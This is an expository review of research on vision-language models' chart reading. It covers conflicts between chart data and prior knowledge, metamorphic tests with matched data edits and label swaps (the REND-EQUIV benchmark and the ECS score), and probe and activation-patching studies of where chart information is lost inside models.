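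Proprietary and open-weight models are about equally affected. The published mean drop for proprietary models is 8.1 points, and the open-weight average fell by 7.7 points, from 59.4% to 51.7%. The published drop for open-weight models, 9.2 points, counts Gemma 4 26B's gain as a loss.

### Thirty people

The researchers also showed the same charts to 30 US participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They told the participants that the questions were about interpreting visualizations, but not that the data were false. The participants gave the chart's answer 60.8% of the time and the factual answer 13.3% of the time. All 30 had a positive VFRI, ranging from +0.12 to +0.94 with an average of +0.64.

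Every participant therefore followed the chart on balance, though not on every question. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the factual answer about as often as the participants did (13.7%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it less than half as often.

The human and model results aren't fully comparable because the participants didn't answer the two sets of control questions. Some may have followed the chart only because they didn't know the facts. Their VFRI also wasn't divided by control scores, so it isn't on quite the same scale as the models'. The human results do show that the charts are readable. After a correction for guessing, the participants scored 53.7% on CVLAT, close to the 51.9% that people had scored on the original VLAT.

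### Telling a model which source to trust

If a model can read a chart but prefers its own knowledge, an instruction might be enough to change its answer. The researchers repeated CVLAT with two prompts. One told the model to rely on established facts wherever the chart contradicted them. The other told it to treat the chart as the ground truth, even where it contradicted what the model knew. The table gives the resulting VFRI for eight of the 15 models:

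| Model | Told to prefer facts | No instruction | Told to follow the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.839 | +0.892 | +0.920 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.497 | +0.669 | +0.910 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.687 | +0.325 | +0.711 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.537 | +0.247 | +0.185 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.268 | +0.172 | +0.784 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.036 | −0.358 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.264 | −0.496 | +0.600 |
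| Grok 4.20 | −0.473 | −0.594 | −0.262 |

The instruction to follow the chart moved 12 of the 15 models significantly towards the chart, which is more than the paper's description of its effect as limited suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three that didn't move, but it was already so near the top of the scale that it had almost no room to improve. After the instruction, only the two Grok models still had a negative VFRI.

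The instruction to prefer facts had more varied effects. Seven models moved significantly towards the facts, six showed no detectable change, and two moved towards the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, from +0.892 to −0.839, so a single paragraph in the prompt can reverse its default of following the chart.

Two models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B, followed the chart more often when told to prefer facts. Their median answer length also grew, from 7 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 212 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 3 to 136 for Qwen3-VL-235B. On a question about national GDP, Qwen3-VL-32B had answered with just the letter of an option. With the new instruction, it began by describing the chart and reading off its values.

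The researchers suggest that checking for a contradiction made these models look at the chart more carefully. This fits another of their experiments, in which Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on reVLAT rose from 54% to 79% when they asked it to describe a chart and extract its values before answering. Charts-of-Thought, a prompting method that makes a model extract the data first, relies on a similar effect. But the two CVLAT prompts differ in more than which source they favour, because the factual one applies only if there is a contradiction, while the visual one always applies. Asking the models to explain their answers on CVLAT, without telling them which source to trust, would show whether the longer answers alone account for the shift.

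GPT-5.5 moved towards the facts when told to, but showed no detectable response to the instruction to follow the chart. On the question about IBM and Facebook, that instruction seems to have had the opposite effect, as the share of answers that followed the chart fell from 97% to 29%. If the other 71% were all factual, the VFRI for that question would fall from +0.94 to −0.42.

The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5.5 relies on its prior knowledge, but this doesn't account for why it followed this chart almost every time without the instruction. Mentioning a possible conflict may have triggered recall of the facts, though the researchers did not test this.

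### Quick answers to an ambiguous question

These results come from models answering quickly. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed, which makes repeated runs more consistent, and told the models to reply with a single letter. GPT-5.5's accuracy on reVLAT rose from 66% to 88% when it could explain its answer, and its preference on CVLAT might also change if it could do the same there.

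The lowest reasoning setting also differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and both Grok models ran with no reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with low reasoning, which could account for part of its lead. The researchers also ran all the open-weight models except Qwen3-VL-235B in compressed versions, which may be less accurate than the full ones.

The best answer may be that the chart shows Mars as larger, but that Jupiter is larger in reality and the labels may have been swapped. CVLAT doesn't allow that answer, because the only options are Mars, Jupiter and "Omit". An assistant that notices the conflict and chooses "Omit" gets no credit for noticing, because the published results count "Omit" together with the distractors.

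The question "Which planet has the larger diameter?" is ambiguous because it doesn't mention the chart. The prompt gives the model the role of analysing data visualizations, which suggests that it should answer from the chart, but "Jupiter" is a true answer to the question as written. If a model tends to give the factual answer, that may partly reflect how it interprets the question.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids this by asking two different questions. It uses 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry.

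*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses two prompts, one asking for the colour in the picture and the other asking what colour a strawberry usually is. It analyses only the images on which a model answers both correctly, which shows that the model can see the colour and also knows the fact. A chart test could apply the same filter by asking "Which planet does the chart show as larger?" and "Which planet is really larger?"

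### When should prior knowledge win?

If a user asks what a chart shows, the chart should decide, however absurd its data. If the user wants to know about the world, the right choice depends on how reliable each source is. Let k be the probability that the model's remembered answer is right, and c the probability that the chart is right. Suppose that their errors are independent, that they disagree, and that one of them is right. The odds in favour of memory are then

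k(1 − c) : c(1 − k).

Suppose that 98% of charts are accurate. A model's memory of a planet's size might be right 99.9% of the time, so if the chart disagrees, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of memory. Its memory of a company's quarterly revenue might be right only 60% of the time, in which case the odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of the chart. Always following the same source would mean choosing the less likely answer in one of these cases.

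Relying on memory over the chart does the most harm when the data are new. As Hong and colleagues point out, a model's knowledge doesn't update in real time, so a chart of this month's figures may contradict what it learned simply because the world has changed. People often consult charts to find such changes. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* therefore recommends models that follow the chart for exploring data and looking for anomalies. It suggests that models that favour facts might offer some protection against misleading charts, but the researchers did not test these models on deliberately deceptive charts.

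A model that overrules a false chart without saying so can leave the user unaware of an error. Suppose an analyst accidentally swaps two rows in a spreadsheet, charts the data and asks a model which region sold more. A model that answers from memory may name the correct region, but the analyst won't learn about the swap. A model that silently follows the chart doesn't reveal it either. Hong and colleagues propose using a model's prior knowledge to warn designers about doubtful data, and Seto and colleagues similarly suggest having models check charts against the underlying numbers and public sources.

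One way to produce such a warning is to combine a model that follows charts with one that favours facts and have a person review their disagreements. A model as responsive to instructions as Gemini 3.1 Pro could perhaps do both, answering once from the chart and once from what it knows. CVLAT's questions could test this if the models could write their own answers. A grader would then check separately whether the model reported what the chart shows and whether it pointed out the conflict.

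## Which reading errors can each kind of test detect?

The tests of altered data and of conflicts with prior knowledge graded each answer against a known correct one. Without an answer key, a tester can still compare a model's answers about a chart and about an edited copy of it, as in the earlier example of doubling every bar. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (August 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban work out which errors this comparison misses.

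Their theory is about consistent misreadings, which follow a fixed rule such as "always add 5". It gives no guarantee for a model that errs differently on every chart.

### Misreading before or after the edit

Suppose the true height of a bar is 40. One edit doubles it and another adds 10. The table shows what four readers answer, and what they should answer given their own first answer:

| Reader | Original (40) | Doubled (80): should answer | Doubled: answers | Plus 10 (50): should answer | Plus 10: answers |
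|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Adds 5 | 45 | 90 | **85** | 55 | 55 |
| Multiplies by 1.1 | 44 | 88 | 88 | 54 | **55** |
| Always answers 40 | 40 | 80 | **40** | 50 | **40** |

(Failures in bold.)

The reader that adds 5 fails the doubling test because the order of the steps matters. Misreading 40 and then doubling gives (40 + 5) × 2 = 90, while doubling 40 and then misreading gives 40 × 2 + 5 = 85. With the plus-10 edit, the order makes no difference, since 40 + 5 + 10 and 40 + 10 + 5 are both 55.

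The expected answer is found by applying the change to the model's misreading of the original chart, whereas the actual answer is the model's misreading of the changed chart. An edit therefore fails to detect a consistent misreading exactly when the misreading and the change commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

If a tester uses several edits, an error goes undetected only if it commutes with every one of them. Adding an edit can therefore shrink the set of undetected errors but never enlarge it.

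### Two edits catch every linear misreading

A linear misreading multiplies the true value by some number and adds another, so a bar of height a is read as αa + β. A correct reader has α = 1 and β = 0. If one edit multiplies the data by c and another adds δ, the gaps between actual and expected answers are

(αca + β) − c(αa + β) = β(1 − c)

(α(a + δ) + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1).

When c ≠ 1 and δ ≠ 0, the first gap is zero only if β = 0, and the second is zero only if α = 1. Both gaps are therefore zero only for a correct reader, so the two edits together detect every linear misreading. Neither gap depends on a, so a single bar is enough.

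The edits have to be separate, because combining them can hide an error that one of them would detect. Suppose one edit doubles the bar and adds 10, turning 40 into 90. A reader that multiplies by 1.1 and adds 1 reads 45 on the original and 100 on the copy. It passes the test despite its error, because 2 × 45 + 10 is 100. Doubling alone would have detected the error, because the reader would answer 89 for the doubled bar instead of 90, twice its first answer.

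In general software testing, finding a small set of checks with guaranteed coverage can require a long search. *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) treats this as a version of Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. For linear misreadings, two lines of algebra are enough to find such a set of checks.

### What the tolerance lets through

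The guarantee holds only if the tester counts any gap as a failure. Khanbayov and Kurban allow numerical answers the usual margin of 5%. With that margin, the reader that multiplies by 1.1 goes undetected under both edits, since 55 is only 1.9% above the expected 54. The reader that adds 5 is still detected, but only just (85 is 5.6% below the expected 90). One that adds 4 would go undetected, although its first answer of 44 is 10% too high.

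Larger edits make this error easier to detect. If the tester adds 60 instead of 10, the reader that multiplies by 1.1 answers 110 where 104 is expected, a gap of 5.8%. Detection therefore depends on the size of the edit as well as its type, which the exact theorem does not show.

A narrower margin would catch more errors, but it would also flag more ordinary imprecision. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 recent models to read single values from figures in biology preprints. GPT-5.6 Sol was within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions but within 2% on 73.8%. The other models' accuracy also fell by at least 11 percentage points at the 2% margin.

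Some errors in the same experiment were not linear. One bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly passed the last labelled tick, at 4, but eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4. Both edits can fail to detect a reader that reports the nearest tick, even when the test allows no tolerance. Suppose the ticks are 10 apart and the reader gives a true value of 12 as 10. Doubling makes the bar 24, which is read as 20, and adding 10 makes it 22, which is also read as 20. Both answers are consistent with the first answer of 10, although that answer was 17% too low.

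The choice of multiplier matters for logarithmic axes, another common source of error in *PlotGround*. On such an axis, 200 lies 30% of the way from 100 to 1,000. A reader that treats the space between those labels as evenly divided will read it as about 371. Multiplying the data by 10 moves the point to the same place between the next two labels, so the reader answers 3,710, ten times its first answer, and passes. Doubling the data reveals the error, because the reader reads 400 as 642 instead of 742, twice its first answer.

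### Why a change of style catches no consistent misreading

When only a chart's style changes, the correct answer stays the same, so a model passes the test if its answer stays the same too. A model that misreads values the same way in every style will therefore pass, whether or not its error is linear. Adding style changes to a set of data edits, however many, would not expose any more errors of this kind.

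The theorem covers only consistent errors, which Khanbayov and Kurban define as errors that do not depend on style. An error caused by an unfamiliar palette is therefore outside the theorem, and a change of style may well catch it. The theorem does show that the limitation is inherent in the method, so redrawing the chart more often or in more varied styles will not remove it. Khanbayov and Kurban credit the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) with identifying the same weakness in tests that reword a prompt.

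How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors where a language model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. These errors were as frequent or more frequent in larger models, and all four detection methods tested had trouble catching them.

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) also provides evidence from images, though it tested how VLMs read screenshots, not charts. One 4-billion-parameter model made 93.2% of its errors on elements it had already misread in earlier screenshots, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read. InternVL3-8B's errors also recurred more often than expected by chance, but by a much smaller margin. A tendency to misread the same elements makes consistent errors plausible, but does not show that a model applies the same numerical rule before and after an edit.

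### Swapping and rotating labels

Errors in names follow the same principle. In the three-bar chart, Birch is the tallest. A reader that always confuses the names Ash and Birch answers "Ash". If the tester swaps those two names on the axis, the tallest bar becomes Ash and the reader answers "Birch". The test requires the answer to change from "Ash" to "Birch" after the swap, so the reader passes despite being wrong both times. LegendBench (Zhang and colleagues) also swaps entries, but it scores answers against a key, so it would count both as wrong.

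Swapping the names Birch and Cedar would reveal this reader's error. The tallest bar is then called Cedar, and the reader answers correctly. But its first answer was "Ash", which the swap does not affect, so it should have answered "Ash" again.

Khanbayov and Kurban count the label confusions that each test misses. With six labels, there are 720 ways to match the true names with the names that a reader reports, including the correct way. A test that swaps two labels misses the 2 × 24 = 48 matchings in which the reader either reports those two names correctly or exchanges them, and matches the other four in any of 24 ways. A cyclic relabelling, which gives each bar the next bar's name and the last bar the first name, misses only the six matchings that shift every name by the same number of places. Both counts include the correct matching, so the swap misses 47 errors and the cyclic relabelling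 misses 5.

With m labels, the counts are 2(m − 2)! for a swap and m for a cyclic relabelling. The swap is better with three labels, the two are equal with four, and the cyclic relabelling is better with five or more. These counts assume that each label is the correct answer to at least one question. A single question tests only one label, so it can miss more errors.

Swaps of different pairs can catch every confusion of labels. The paper's abstract states that no set of swaps can, but the proof covers only repeated swaps of the same pair. For labels A to F, four separate tests are enough: swapping A with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F. A confusion that escapes the first two tests can mix up A and B only with each other, and B and C only with each other. It must therefore leave B unchanged, and so A and C too. The same argument applies to D, E and F with the other two tests.

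Two edits are enough if one of them is a cyclic relabelling. Any confusion that the cyclic relabelling misses shifts all six names by the same number of places. Swapping A with B detects that confusion, because a shift always moves a pair of neighbours away from its original place.

### Does the count predict what happens?

Khanbayov and Kurban tried the swap and the cyclic relabelling on the same 150 six-label charts. The swap flagged 8 charts (5.3%) and the cyclic relabelling flagged 66 (44.0%). Sixty charts failed only the cyclic test, and two failed only the swap test.

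This eightfold increase agrees with the formula only by coincidence. They describe it as an almost exact match for the theory because 48 / 6 = 8, but 48 and 6 are the numbers of confusions that the swap and the cyclic relabelling miss, not the numbers they catch. If all 719 possible confusions were equally common and the tester asked about every label, the swap would catch 93% of them and the cyclic relabelling 99%. The experiment is still good evidence that moving every label exposes more failures than moving two. A full comparison also needs each edit's false-alarm rate, since moving six names gives a model more chances to make a new mistake.

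More than half of the charts passed both tests, probably partly because many wrong names come from choosing the wrong bar. Suppose a reader wrongly thinks the third bar is the tallest and reads its name, Cedar, correctly. After any relabelling, it will report the third bar's new name, as the test requires. Changing the names cannot expose this error, though changing the bars' heights might. Earlier experiments by Niu and colleagues suggest that small models follow changed names well on simple charts, which would leave misjudged bars as an important source of error.

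### A benchmark with matched edits

Khanbayov and Kurban built REND-EQUIV to test the theory more broadly. For each dataset, it includes the original chart, eight versions in other styles, and up to three edited versions in the original style. Each run has 300 datasets, 50 for each of six chart types. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B on five runs each.

The Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS) is the share of edits to a chart that change the model's answer as they should. It requires no answer key or training. Names must match exactly, and numbers must be within 5%. A score below 0.5 marks the answer as unreliable.

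The main test concerns confident errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats on at least 75% of the restyled charts. This is the agreement measure that Khanbayov and Kurban introduced with RENDEQ. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 97 confident errors on 900 charts, about a third of all its mistakes. The table shows how many of them each edit exposed:

| Edit | What the answer should do | Confident errors exposed |
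|---|---|---|
| Change the range of the axis | Stay the same | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Swap two labels | Follow the swap | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Delete the largest item | Move to the runner-up | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Add a constant | Rise by that amount | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Multiply a series | Change in proportion | 57 of 64 (89%) |

The numerical edits exposed far more errors than the label swaps and axis changes did, and the same was true of the other two models. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted this order before running the test. The prediction for axis changes follows from the theorem, because changing an axis does not alter the correct answer. The 13 errors that axis changes exposed cannot have been fully consistent.

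The prediction that swaps would expose almost no errors is harder to derive, since in theory a swap misses only 48 of 720 matchings. It also failed for InternVL2-8B, where swaps exposed 52.5% of confident errors, mostly on grouped bars, compared with 28.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of mistake each model makes. That is reasonable, but it means that ranking the edits requires knowing those mistakes as well as the theory.

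The high rates for the numerical edits don't confirm that the errors were linear. A model will also usually fail if it misreads the original and the copy in different ways, or if it misreads the original but reads the copy correctly. The second kind of failure may have inflated the result for adding a constant, because the models were 3.8 to 8.4 points more accurate on those copies than on the originals. Deleting the largest item raised accuracy by 6.9 to 12.5 points, and the other three edits changed it by at most 2.3 points.

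### Half of the confident errors

Overall, ECS flagged 53.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confident errors, at a threshold where it also flagged 14% of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, the probability the model assigned to its own words flagged 25.8% of them. Asking about the same chart eight times and comparing the answers flagged 23.1% or 25.6%, depending on the measure, but these two figures are based on only 39 errors.

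Agreement across styles flagged none of the errors, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had selected errors with high agreement. A related method that also rewords the question flagged none of ten errors. It reused some of the same restyled charts, so its result only weakly supports the claim that all invariance tests miss errors of this kind.

ECS is useful for more than detecting confident errors. On all 900 charts, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.881, compared with 0.788 for agreement across styles, although the paper's discussion states the opposite order. Taking the lower of the two scores for each chart raised the AUROC to 0.906, and the other two models reached about 0.89 this way. ECS also requires fewer answers per chart than agreement does, at most four instead of nine.

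The detections were concentrated in one chart type:

| Chart type | Confident errors | Flagged by ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | 37 | 37 |
| Grouped bar | 30 | 1 |
| The other four types | 30 | 13 |

Outside pie charts, ECS caught 14 of 60 confident errors (23%). Its perfect result on pie charts is a little suspicious, because doubling every value does not change the slices. If a pie chart does not print its amounts, the picture stays the same while the expected answer doubles, so any model that repeats its answer fails. Adding a constant does change the slices, so reporting the two edits separately for pie charts would help show whether this happened.

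Averaging the tests into one ECS score also hides some failures. Every chart's tests include an axis change, which a consistent misreader passes. If the other two edits are doubling the data and adding 10, the reader that adds 5 fails only the doubling test and scores 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't flag it. At least one edit exposed 69 of the 97 confident errors, but the averaged score flagged only about 52.

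Raising the threshold to 0.70 recovers some of them. On two of the runs, detection rose from 50.0% to 69.0% and false alarms rose from 4.0% to 13.8%. The 4.0% is hard to reconcile with the 14% given for the same 0.5 threshold over all three runs, because the third run would then need a false alarm rate of about 34%. If the lower figure is right, the comparison above favored the rival methods by allowing them a 14% false alarm rate.

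### Errors labelled by hand

Selecting errors by whether they agree across styles could favour data edits, so Khanbayov and Kurban took 200 wrong answers from the three models, whether or not they agreed, and sorted them by hand. They classed 151 as linear misreadings and the other 49 as label confusions. Data edits detected 92.1% of the linear misreadings and 29.8% of the label confusions.

This removes the concern about selection, and the difference in detection is large. It is weaker evidence on whether real errors are linear. Any single wrong number equals the true value plus some constant, and any single wrong name fits some confusion of labels, so the sorting mostly separates numerical answers from names. A tester would need a model's readings of several values on similar charts to find out whether it adds a constant. The tick marks and logarithmic axes in *PlotGround* suggest that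 some errors would not fit a line.

### Trying it on published charts

These edits require the data behind the chart, as does redrawing it in another style. To test a model this way on a published chart, researchers must first recover the chart's data.

Khanbayov and Kurban tried this in a pilot with 300 ChartQA questions. They set aside 70 whose answers were not numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash successfully extracted data tables for 218 of the other 230. They redrew each chart from its table in Matplotlib, made a copy with all the values doubled, and asked two other models about both charts.

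| Model | Correct answers | Failed the doubling test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.7% | 22.0% |

An extraction error does not invalidate the comparison. If the program turns a 40 into a 42, both redrawn charts start from 42, and the model's answer should still double. But the test measures how the model reads the redrawn chart, and in earlier experiments GPT-4o's answers changed considerably when a Matplotlib chart replaced the original image.

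GPT-4o failed the test more often than it gave a wrong answer, so at least 9% of its answers were correct and still failed. Some of these failures may have occurred because it misread only the doubled chart, and others because of the edit itself. Doubling the data does not double a count, though counting questions made up only 1.4% of the answers. Doubling can also produce impossible values, such as a 60% share that becomes 120%, which a model could reasonably treat as errors. The pilot used only doubling, so it could not detect purely proportional errors.

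### When the easier test works better

Data edits are not always the more sensitive test. Khanbayov and Kurban report that in earlier work on classification software, relabelling caught the most faults and rescaling was among the tests that caught the fewest, the reverse of their own result. They attribute the reversal to the different kinds of fault involved.

The original results are more mixed. In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) planted bugs in two such programs. In a nearest-neighbour program, relabelling the classes exposed 15 of 21 effective bugs and rescaling exposed none. In a naive Bayes program, relabelling exposed 17 of 22 and rescaling exposed 18, so the order was not reversed there. Unlike REND-EQUIV's rescaling test, theirs was an invariance test, because it rescaled the inputs and required the predicted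 class to stay the same. The 18 bugs it exposed show that such tests can find many faults, provided that the faults depend on what the test changes.

In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) found a clearer case in word problems. They asked five small models each problem again, once with a harmless clause added and once with an edit meant to change the answer, such as turning "increased" into "decreased". The harmless clause changed 71.8% of the wrong answers but only 8.9% of the correct ones. After the other edit, the models repeated wrong and correct answers at almost the same rate (11.4% and 10.3%).

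Most wrong answers in that experiment were evidently unstable, so a stability test was enough to find them. The edits meant to change the answer also provided a weaker test than those in REND-EQUIV. They usually established only that the answer should change, not what it should become, so a model could pass by replacing one wrong answer with another.

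## Where in the model does the chart's evidence get lost?

Suppose Cedar rises to 60 in the three-bar chart and a model still names Birch as the tallest bar. We can tell that the answer is wrong, but not where the error arose. The visual encoder may have failed to capture Cedar's height. It may have captured the height, but the language model didn't use it. Or the model may have written "Birch is the tallest" early in its reasoning and then relied on that sentence instead of the image.

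These explanations make different predictions, including some about probes. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a model's internal numbers.

| What went wrong | Can a probe recover Cedar's height? | Is the answer right without written reasoning? | Does supplying the heights as text help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder missed the height | No | No | Yes |
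| The language model did not use the height | Yes | No | Yes |
| A false sentence outweighed the image | Yes | Yes | Less, once the model has written the sentence |

Supplying the heights would also improve the answers of a model that captured them but didn't use them, so an improvement doesn't show that the encoder missed them.

### Errors that look like misperception

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, tested perception by drawing 1,000 small datasets as 14 types of chart. No dataset had more than five points. The models answered ten kinds of question about each chart, from reading one value to putting all the values in order. These are GPT-4o's average scores:

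| What varies with the value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length | 17.6% |
| Colour | 21.1% |
| Area | 22.6% |
| Position | 41.2% |
| Position and length | 22.9% |
| Position and area | 24.4% |
| Position, length and area (ordinary bars) | 53.4% |
| Ordinary bars with printed values | 85.0% |

The scores are now out of date, but poor perception alone doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 24.4% when a mark's area varied along with its position, even though this change removes no information. The model probably depended on familiar designs, so its 17.6% accuracy on charts that used only length reflects the unusual design as well as trouble judging length, even though the prompt explained how to read the chart.

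To find which parts of a chart affected the answer, the researchers divided each of 100 bar charts into 144 regions, painted over one region at a time and measured how the model's output changed. In 86 charts, the regions that affected the output of the open-weight model InternVL2 matched the ones a person had marked as relevant, but the model still gave a wrong value for 34 of those charts. When the values were printed on the charts, the regions matched in 92 charts and the model gave 13 wrong values.

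Some newer models are much better at comparing charts. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) shows models each pair of charts twice, swapping the charts' positions the second time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on fine differences and GPT-5.2 scored 79.7%, while most open-weight models scored below 50%. One of them, DeepSeek-VL, chose the first chart 99.9% of the time.

*Do MLLMs See What We See?* (Duan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models fail by having four of them explain their answers to reVLAT, the literacy test with random data. Each model answered the 53 questions five times, with the options in different orders. Qwen3-VL was right 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 75%, Gemini 2.5 73% and GPT-5 49%. The researchers sorted all 309 errors into misunderstood questions, misperceptions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies.

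All four models had trouble with pie charts and stacked bars. Claude scored 47% on pies and 72% on stacked bars, and Qwen3-VL scored 67% and 52%. Duan and colleagues attribute nearly half of Claude's errors to these two chart types, but the share calculated from these scores is only 15 of 67. For Qwen3-VL it is 17 of 36, which is nearly half. Claude's main error on both chart types was misreading values. Its errors on line and area charts were spread more evenly over faulty reasoning and inconsistency.

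One of Claude's answers shows how hard it is to assign an error to a single cause. Claude was asked how many Asian countries have slower internet than South Korea, and the correct answer was 8. It put South Korea at 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam, which it put at 16.8, but then answered 11. The other eight countries on its list were all below 14.5, so the values it wrote down imply the correct answer.

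Even a clear misreading doesn't show which part of the model failed. If a model writes 40 for a bar at 50, its explanation would look the same whether the encoder lost the bar's height or the language model failed to extract it from the encoder's output.

### What probes recover

The visual encoder typically produces a list of numbers for each small patch of the image, and an adapter converts these lists into a form the language model can process. At each layer of the language model, every patch and word has its own list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as a point's position.

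In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes on scatter plots with up to 16 points. The probes recovered the points' coordinates with 100% accuracy from the visual encoders of all three open-weight models they tested. But when the researchers asked Llama 3.2 11B to list the coordinates, its accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on more crowded ones. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the probes became much less accurate inside the language model. The researchers conclude that the main loss occurs at the handoff from the visual encoder to the language model.

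Supplying the correct coordinates helped both models on most basic tasks, as this explanation predicts. But it made all three models worse at tasks that depend on the overall pattern of many points, such as judging a correlation, so a list of coordinates can't replace everything a model gets from the image. The third model, InternVL3 14B, listed coordinates almost perfectly even on crowded plots. The points sat at whole-number positions on a small grid, which made the test easy for an encoder.

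Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not Routed*, used probes to study why models do worse with charts than with tables of the same data. They took 162 claims from scientific papers, each with a table in text form and four charts of its data. A model had to decide whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The probes predicted the same verdict, as follows:

1. Run the model on every claim with its evidence, and record the activations at one layer.
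2. Train the probe on 161 of the claims.
3. Test it on the remaining claim, and repeat until each claim has been left out once.
4. Do the same for every other layer.

If h is the activation, the probe's probability that the claim is supported is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are the weights and constant that it learns, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In one version, h comes from the last position in the prompt, where the model begins its answer. In the other, h is the average over all positions. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent and the probes' best AUROC times 100, so a useless probe would score about 50.

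| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy with the table | 67.5 | 80.9 | 69.1 |
| Model's accuracy with a basic bar chart | 66.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 |
| Model's accuracy with a line chart | 56.2 | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| Last-position probe, table | 72.7 | 83.4 | 72.2 |
| Last-position probe, bar chart | 61.9 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| All-position probe, bar chart | 88.3 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
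| Probe with the claim but no evidence | 58.5 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

On the bar chart, the probes did much better when they used every position than when they used only the last. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the chart's information but don't carry it to the position where they form the answer. The gap between probe and model is largest for InternVL3-8B. A probe on its averaged activations judged 82.7% of the bar-chart claims correctly, while the model itself judged 56.2% correctly.

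That comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples of this task and because the researchers, as they acknowledge, chose the best layer using the test results. Oddly, the all-position probes scored higher with charts (84 to 89) than with tables (65 to 70), although the models answered better with tables. The researchers suggest that chart information is spread more widely across positions. The probes may also have picked up a cue in the images that happens to correlate with the verdict. Giving a probe the chart without the claim could test this.

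The two model families also differed in attention, the weighting that determines how much each position draws on the others. At the final layer, the last position in the Qwen models gave the image only 4% to 11% of the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, compared with 93% in InternVL3-8B. Kumar and colleagues infer that the Qwen models largely bypass the chart, while InternVL3-8B attends to it but fails to integrate the information. Asking the models to describe the chart first lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 20.3 points and raised InternVL3-8B's by 3.7 points, a gain of only six claims.

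Low attention to the image at the final layer is weak evidence that a model answered without using the chart, because the information may have moved from the image to other positions at an earlier layer. On the basic bar chart, both Qwen models were in fact more accurate than InternVL3-8B.

### Moving activations from one chart to another

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests for use by replacing part of the model's internal state and checking whether the answer changes, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) explains. Niu and colleagues applied it to their synthetic bar charts. For a bar at 40, one version of the experiment works like this:

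1. Draw an altered chart with the bar one tick higher, at 45.
2. Run the model on the original chart and store its activations.
3. Run it on the altered chart, but replace the activations for one part of the image with the stored ones.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves back from 45 to 40.

Let M be the log-probability of the answer 40 minus that of 45. The measure, called restoration, is

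R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered).

If M is 6 on the original chart, −6 on the altered one and 3 after patching, R is 9/12 = 0.75. A patch with no effect gives 0, and one that fully restores the original preference gives 1.

Patching the region around the bar's top, where the two charts differ, gave an average R of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 for InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, even though the body covered more than twice as many image positions. The models therefore carry the value mainly at the top of the bar. Patching the body still had some effect, which suggests that the encoder also spreads some information about height to nearby patches. This fits Tartaglini and colleagues' finding that information becomes less localised in an encoder's deeper layers.

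By the middle layers of the language model, part of the information from the legend has moved to the words of the question. After two legend entries swapped places, patching the legend restored the original answer in the early layers but had less effect later on. In the middle layers, patching the series name in the question restored the answer instead. To test whether the two were connected, Niu and colleagues restored the legend's activations at an early layer and then reset those of the series name at a deeper one. R fell from 0.97 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.91 to 0.70 for InternVL3.5-8B. Resetting the bars had almost no effect. Because the question already carries some of the legend's information, low attention to the image at the end of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's processing doesn't show that the model ignored the chart.

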